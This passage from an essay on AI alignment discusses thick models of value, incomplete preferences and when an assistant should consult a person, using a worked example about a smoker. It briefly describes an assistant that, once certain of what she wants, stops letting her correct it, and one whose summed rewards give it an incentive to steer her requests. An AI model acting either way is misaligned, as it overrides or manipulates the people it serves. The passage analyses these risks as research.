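*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value. A list of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't solve the problem, because they are too open to interpretation and people can fill them with slogans.

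They describe four kinds of restriction, which designers can combine:

- A value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude acquiring wealth.
- It must have a connection to real practices or moral situations.
- It must pass a basic test of fitness, such as remaining useful from many points of view.
- It must improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting something the earlier one overlooked.

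One method, moral graph elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice. The smoker might say that on a good break she looks for company and ten minutes away from her desk. A helper could then look for ways to give her both without cigarettes.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The smoker's answer, like any other she gives about herself, could also be self-deceiving. And a model that excludes addictions from the start may misdescribe Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction. Edelman and colleagues argue that nobody can avoid such assumptions, because a researcher could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, and choosing among them already requires some idea of what people value. That is a fair reply, but it means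 that thick models rest on normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, with the advantage that these assumptions are explicit.

### Letting people say they can't choose

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an assistant that can carry out a plan, drop it or let the person decide. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will leave the decision to her only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

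A made-up example shows why. An assistant is deciding whether to cancel the smoker's regular cigarette order. Cancelling is worth 10 to her if she wants to quit and −10 if she doesn't, and leaving the order alone is worth 0. If the assistant asks her whether she wants to quit, she gives the right answer 90% of the time. Let q be the assistant's estimate of the probability that she wants to quit.

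| What the assistant does | Expected value | If q = 0.5 | If q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the order | 20q − 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks her | 10q − 1 | 4 | 9 |

Asking is best when q is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, the assistant gives more weight to its own estimate than to her answer, so she can't correct the estimate if it is wrong.

Forced choices make this worse. Developers usually require annotators to pick one of two answers, even if the annotators find them incomparable. Such an annotator may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will look error-prone to the assistant. If the smoker's answers looked like coin tosses, asking her would be worth 10q − 5, which is never more than the better of the other two actions. The assistant would have no reason to consult her, even though she wasn't making a mistake.

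One proposal drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. People could then report that they can't compare two options, and the assistant could represent each person's preferences with several utility functions instead of one. For the smoker, one function might reflect her health and another her enjoyment, so the assistant needn't treat her indecision as an error. Under the same proposal, an instruction to shut down would outrank any gain from finishing a task, however large.

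Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the AI assistant itself incomplete preferences. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for each cigarette order it fills for a smoker and 4 for each day it helps her not to smoke. If it adds up rewards across both kinds of request, it has an incentive to encourage her to order cigarettes. They propose that the assistant instead prefer doing any given series of requests well to doing it badly, but have no preference between different series. It would then have no reason to influence what she asks for. They add that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

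### When the person is absent or silent

A common objection to all these proposals is that a helper must sometimes act without consulting anyone. Suppose the smoker is away and can't be reached, and her friend is stocking her kitchen. She usually buys cigarettes, but last month she said she wanted to quit. Whether or not he buys them, he seems to be guessing what she wants.

A follower of Sugden could tell him to buy the cigarettes, since she can always leave them unopened. But if he can afford only one of the two, cigarettes or patches, each purchase would give her an option the other wouldn't, so the opportunity criterion can't rank them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's criterion doesn't settle which to buy either, because it concerns what she knows about her own choices, and he can't tell her anything while she is away.

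Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but that this is separate from learning how to help someone given those preferences. The assistant must still guess, but the guess can be much narrower than a reconstruction of everything she wants. The friend only has to estimate what she would like to find in her kitchen this week. He can treat his estimate as uncertain and choose something she can easily reverse, such as buying patches and leaving her the money for cigarettes.

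Even this narrow guess depends on an assumption about whether her words or her habits are better evidence. The harder she is to reach, the more often he will have to guess. In the example of the cancelled order, if asking her reduces the payoff by 2, it is worthwhile only when q is between 0.3 and 0.7, and if it reduces the payoff by more than 4, it is never worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when communication reduces the payoff, an assistant that is certain what a person wants will never consult her, even if she never makes mistakes.

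The objection doesn't favour preference purification, because anyone who reconstructs her true preference also has to guess. What the friend does when she gets home matters more. He will ask her if he knows he was guessing, but he may go on buying patches if he thinks he has discovered what she really wants.
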